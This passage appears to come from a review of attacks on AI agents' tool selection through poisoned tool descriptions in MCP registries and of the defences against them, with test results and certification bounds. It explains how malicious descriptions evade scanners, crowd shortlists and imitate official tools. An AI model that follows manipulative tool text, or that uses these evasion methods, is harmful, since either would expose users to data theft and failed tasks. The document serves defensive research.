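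These percentages are based on only seven malicious entries per dataset, so 85.71% means six out of seven. On ToolBench, the windowed version caught none of the tree-search entries and two of the gradient ones. It also flagged about 3% of the 9,650 benign tools, so a reviewer would have to check nearly 290 benign entries to find those two.

Shi and colleagues explain that ToolHijacker's descriptions contain no instructions unrelated to the task. Some do tell the agent to choose the tool, as the tests of TSA showed. But the selector is already choosing a tool, so such a command doesn't divert the model from its task as an order to send an email would. AMA and TSA produce descriptions with no commands at all.

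Jia and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign against ContextLeak. Both did better, but the model used in the test rarely chose the right tool even without a defence.

Warning the model doesn't help much either. When Wang added a system-prompt warning that some tools were commercial partners, only one of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the sales-heavy tool noticeably less often (by 12 percentage points). Isolated planning stops one tool's description from influencing calls to another tool, but it doesn't determine which of two competing tools is better.

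### What description scanners catch

A registry or host can scan each entry before any agent reads it. MCPScan, AntGroup's scanner for MCP tools, has two stages that examine the tool's code and a third that asks a language model to label the description as malicious, suspect or safe. Only the third stage was relevant in Jia and colleagues' tests, because ContextLeak puts its attack in the description. That stage missed all 200 malicious descriptions and flagged about 1% of the benign ones.

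Scanners missed nearly all of TSA's tool descriptions, and most of GRAFT's descriptions got past five filters. But a language model flagged most of ToolHijacker's entries in one test, so scanning can catch the cruder attacks.

Catching commands may force attackers to use weaker text. For example, AMA's untargeted entries worked far less well on GPT-4o mini without a direct command. But this defence would do little against TSA, which doesn't rely on commands. Attackers can also run a publicly available scanner on their own drafts and publish only those that pass.

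### Separating facts from sales text

Wang recommends that registries list each tool's capabilities and limits in structured fields, hide the provider's sales text from agents, and randomise the order of the tools. Wang tested parts of this design but not a complete registry.

In the test of structured fields, an agent chose between an adequate tool and a praised tool whose numerical limit was too low for the task. The table shows the percentage of times each model chose the adequate tool.

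| What the agent read | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary description with praise | 49 | 89 |
| Structured fields with praise | 75 | 87 |
| Structured fields only | 88 | 100 |

Without praise, nano chose the adequate tool 84% of the time even from an ordinary description. Most of the improvement could therefore come from removing the praise. A registry could do this by rewriting descriptions in neutral prose, though Wang didn't test automatic rewriting.

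The fields helped most when a task needed 15 web sources and the praised tool returned only five. The rate of correct choices rose from 43% to 100% for nano and from 58% to 100% for mini. Nano still chose wrongly in 30% of cases when the task involved a 300 MB file and the tools' limits were 5 MB and 2 GB. Wang suggests stating limits in the units that normally appear in users' tasks.

Neutral rewriting has the same weakness as VIGIL's rewriting step. It leaves in false claims about what a tool does because they read like facts. Structured fields have the same problem if the provider fills them in. For example, an attacker can enter a limit of 2 GB for a tool that doesn't process files.

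A registry would therefore have to verify the fields, and Wang didn't test how well that would work. This should be easier than verifying praise, because the registry can send a 300 MB file to a tool that claims to accept one. However, a malicious tool could still pass such a test by doing the advertised job while stealing the user's data.

Labelling tools as sponsored is a milder defence. In exploratory tests, the label lowered the sales-heavy tool's selection rate by 26 to 34 percentage points on four of five models, but by only 3 points on DeepSeek-V3. The registry also has to identify which tools to label, since attackers won't disclose their own.

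Randomising the order of tools conflicts with the July 2026 revision of MCP, whose list of changes recommends that servers return tools in a fixed order, partly so that model providers can reuse stored work on identical prompts (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A host can still shuffle the tools afterwards, but if it loads the whole list each time, less of that work can be reused. Shuffling a retriever's shortlist should reduce reuse less, because the shortlist already changes from one request to the next.

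### Choosing at random among suitable tools

Blankenstein and colleagues propose removing the tools that don't suit the request and then picking uniformly at random from the rest, so that the final choice doesn't depend on praise in a tool's description or on its place in the list. They report that this substantially reduced bias towards particular tools and that the agent could still handle most tasks.

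For an attacker, the chance of being chosen becomes

$$P(\text{malicious tool chosen}) = \frac{m}{m + h}$$

where $m$ is the number of malicious tools that pass the filter and $h$ the number of honest ones. One malicious tool among five gets 20% of requests, however persuasive its description is. With one malicious and one honest tool, the chance is 50%, compared with TSA's success rate of about 90% on GPT-5.

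By the same formula, if four of an attacker's tools and one honest tool pass the filter, the agent chooses one of the attacker's tools 80% of the time. Random choice therefore makes flooding more attractive, so this defence needs a limit on the number of tools per publisher.

Repeated use also weakens random selection. If an agent chooses a tool at random for each request, with a 20% chance of picking the malicious one each time, the chance of picking it at least once in ten requests is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Keeping the first choice for later requests would protect four in five users on average, but the rest would use the malicious tool every time.

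Blankenstein and colleagues designed the method to treat competing providers fairly, and it does that better than it protects users. A fast, cheap tool has no advantage over a slow, expensive one if both pass the filter. The filter also has to identify suitable tools, presumably from the same descriptions that attackers write.

### Verified publishers and protected names

Registries can confirm who publishes a tool and stop others from using the same or a similar name. Shen and colleagues note that MCP doesn't require servers to prove their identity cryptographically or show that their content is unaltered. In practice, users trust a server based on its web address or its location on their device. The researchers recommend signed tool lists and mutual authentication, in which the agent's side and the server prove their identities to each other.

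Protected names would help against imitation, and verified identities would make it harder to evade a limit on tools per publisher. Verification would mainly burden new developers, who would have to complete it before agents could find their tools.

Neither measure checks whether a description is true, and an attacker who steals a publisher's account also gets its verified status. Registries also need to show that status where publishers can't edit it. If a publisher can write "official" in a description, the model may not be able to tell that the registry never confirmed it.

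### Pinning an approved entry

Pinning guards against rug pulls that change a tool's entry after the user has approved it. It works as follows:

1. When someone approves a tool, the host stores a fingerprint of the complete entry, including the argument descriptions.
2. Each time the host fetches the tool list, it calculates the fingerprint again.
3. If the two match, the agent can use the tool. If they differ, the host withholds the new entry until someone approves it.

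In step 3, the host must keep the changed entry out of the model's context, not just block calls to the tool, because a poisoned description can do harm even if the model never chooses the tool.

A fingerprint reveals any change to the text, so pinning doesn't depend on recognising suspicious text. But a server can change its code without changing the entry, and the fingerprint won't reveal that. Legitimate updates also trigger approval requests, and users who get many of these may stop reading them.

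Pinning also needs an approved version to compare with, but an agent that searches an open registry for each task keeps finding tools that nobody has approved for it.

### What the July 2026 MCP revision requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification uses "must" for binding rules and "should" for recommendations. The table summarises its revised page on tools and the list of changes.

| Protection | Status in the July 2026 revision |
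|---|---|
| Unique tool names within one server | Recommended |
| Unique tool names across servers | No rule; hosts should find a way to tell such tools apart |
| Distrust of annotations from untrusted servers | Required |
| Distrust of descriptions | No matching rule |
| Notice that a tool list has changed | Recommended, for hosts that subscribe to notices |
| Pinned or signed tool entries | Not required |
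| Fresh approval after a change | Not required |
| A person who can refuse a tool call | Recommended |

When tools have the same name, the specification suggests adding a server identifier to each one. It advises against using the name the server gives itself as this identifier, because another server may use the same name.

The revision also requires servers to state how long a host may treat a tool list as fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's example. This reduces traffic but doesn't pin the tool list, because the host may accept whatever the server sends once that period ends.

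Another rule forbids a server from varying its tool list between connections, although the list may depend on the user's permissions. If servers follow this rule, an auditor with the same permissions as a user gets the same list. A malicious server can break the rule, or give different entries to accounts it recognises as auditors'.

Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revised MCP specification moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the devices where agents run. Kale is discussing sessions and credentials, but most protections for tool selection also depend on what each host or registry chooses to add.

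### Small curated pools

An organisation can instead give its agents a short list of reviewed tools. This reduces the chance that a malicious tool is in the pool, so it works regardless of how easily the model is persuaded. In the previous section's exchange-rate example, lowering that chance from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the harmful acts from 288 to about 29, with the same retriever and model.

The drawback of a curated pool is that the agent can't use tools nobody has reviewed. Reviewing every tool would be a lot of work in a registry that grows as fast as the official MCP one. Reviewers can also miss a carefully written malicious description, and a reviewed tool can change later, so the pool needs pinning as well.

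### LLMCert-T: testing the whole selection process

A defence may stop the attacks its developers tried and fail against others. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, present a test called LLMCert-T that puts the retriever and selector under pressure from a stream of new tools. It then calculates an upper limit on how often they choose a satisfactory tool. One trial works like this:

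1. The test draws a user request. The pool contains 300 honest tools.
2. A small language model writes five new tools designed to cause a particular kind of failure. A program makes them more convincing by copying an honest tool's argument list, replacing letters with lookalikes and adding markers such as "v2" or "[official]".
3. The retriever shortlists ten tools, and the selector picks one.
4. The language model learns which tool the selector picked and writes five new tools to replace the previous five. This continues for ten rounds.

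A trial succeeds only if the agent picks a satisfactory tool in every round:

$$Z = \prod_{r=1}^{10} J_r$$

Here $J_r$ is 1 if the choice in round $r$ was satisfactory and 0 if it wasn't, so a single bad choice makes $Z$ zero. This strict rule suits tools that can do irreversible damage. Yeon and colleagues also describe a looser version for tasks in which the agent can try again.

The share of successful trials is only an estimate of the true probability, because another set of trials would give a slightly different result. The Clopper-Pearson bound, a statistical method from 1934, takes this into account. For $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the upper bound $p_u$ solves

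$$\sum_{j=0}^{s} \binom{n}{j}\, p_u^{\,j}\, (1 - p_u)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

The left side is the chance of getting $s$ or fewer successes if the true probability is $p_u$. If the true probability were higher, that chance would be below 5%, so the method rules out higher values with 95% confidence.

The simplest case is 1,000 trials with no successes. The equation becomes $(1 - p_u)^{1000} = 0.05$, which gives an upper bound of about 0.3%. The true success rate could be above zero, but it is probably not above this bound.

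Suppose 180 of the 1,000 trials succeed. The observed rate is 0.18, and solving the equation gives an upper bound of about 0.201. If 18 of 100 trials succeeded, the observed rate would be the same, but the bound would be about 0.26 because fewer trials give a less precise estimate.

An upper bound on a system's success rate can show that the system is unreliable, but not that it is safe. An upper bound of 0.20 means that the system probably succeeds in at most a fifth of trials, while a bound of 0.90 only leaves good performance possible. Showing that a system is reliable requires a high lower bound. For 180 successes in 1,000 trials, the lower bound is only about 0.16.

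### Results with and without defences

Yeon and colleagues tested five kinds of pressure and five defences, using Llama 3.1 8B as the main selector. The defended retriever removes near-duplicates and converts lookalike letters to ordinary ones. The anomaly monitor flags suspicious patterns, such as warnings, endorsements by known brands and claims about permissions. The table gives the upper bounds after ten rounds, and higher is better.

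| What the added tools do | No defence | Defended retriever | Anomaly monitor | StruQ | SecAlign | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look authoritative but don't do the job | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Crowd the shortlist with near-copies | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Ask for more permissions than the user has | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
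| Make the agent refuse | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Do a related but different task | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

No defence raised the bound above 0.50 for either of the two most damaging kinds of pressure. The defended retriever helped most against crowding, the problem it was built for, but made almost no difference against authoritative-looking tools. With 1,000 trials, differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

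One of the authoritative-looking tools, "TimeBridge Pro [official]", had a name and description but no working function. The selector still chose it over a real booking tool in nine of ten rounds. The July 2026 MCP revision recommends that tool names contain only unaccented Latin letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. A host that enforced this would reject this tool's name and any name with lookalike letters from another alphabet, but a provider could still write "official" in the description.

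The crowding attack pushed every satisfactory tool off the shortlist in 21% of trials in the first round and in 89% within ten rounds. The five added tools couldn't fill all ten places, but they took enough to displace satisfactory tools that ranked lower.

Yeon and colleagues separated the retriever's failures from the selector's by always including a suitable tool in the shortlist. This raised the bound from 0.20 to 0.43 against authoritative-looking tools, but the selector still often chose an unsuitable tool.

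Yeon and colleagues conclude that curating tool pools isn't enough, but their test only guaranteed that a suitable tool was present. It left the misleading tools on the list, so it didn't measure what happens when curation succeeds in keeping them out.

### How to read the bounds

The figures near 0.20 are for ten good choices in a row, each against newly written competitors, so they don't mean that an agent chooses correctly in only one of five requests. With authoritative-looking tools added, the bound fell from 0.81 to 0.50 after one round, 0.30 after five and 0.20 after ten. The drop after one round is still large, and that figure is closer to what a user would experience with a single request.

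The test also gives the user's request and the selector's choice to the model that writes the attacker's new tools. A real publisher can tell when an agent calls the publisher's own tool, but usually not which competitor's tool the agent chose instead. Without this feedback, the bound for authoritative-looking tools was 0.37 instead of 0.20. ToolHijacker's attacker has neither the user's request nor the selector's choice.

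The 95% confidence accounts only for random sampling from these artificial tools, not for how closely they resemble the tools in a real registry. A more capable model might also write more misleading tools.

The four selectors (Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 14B) had only 4 to 14 billion parameters. Their bounds all fell to about 0.20 under the two most damaging kinds of pressure, although the models chose correctly 71% to 77% of the time in an unaltered pool. These bounds can't be applied to the large models of late 2026, which might be better at rejecting a tool that doesn't do the job. Size alone may not protect them when the malicious tool does appear to do the job, since GPT-5 chose TSA's near-copies more often than the smaller models did.
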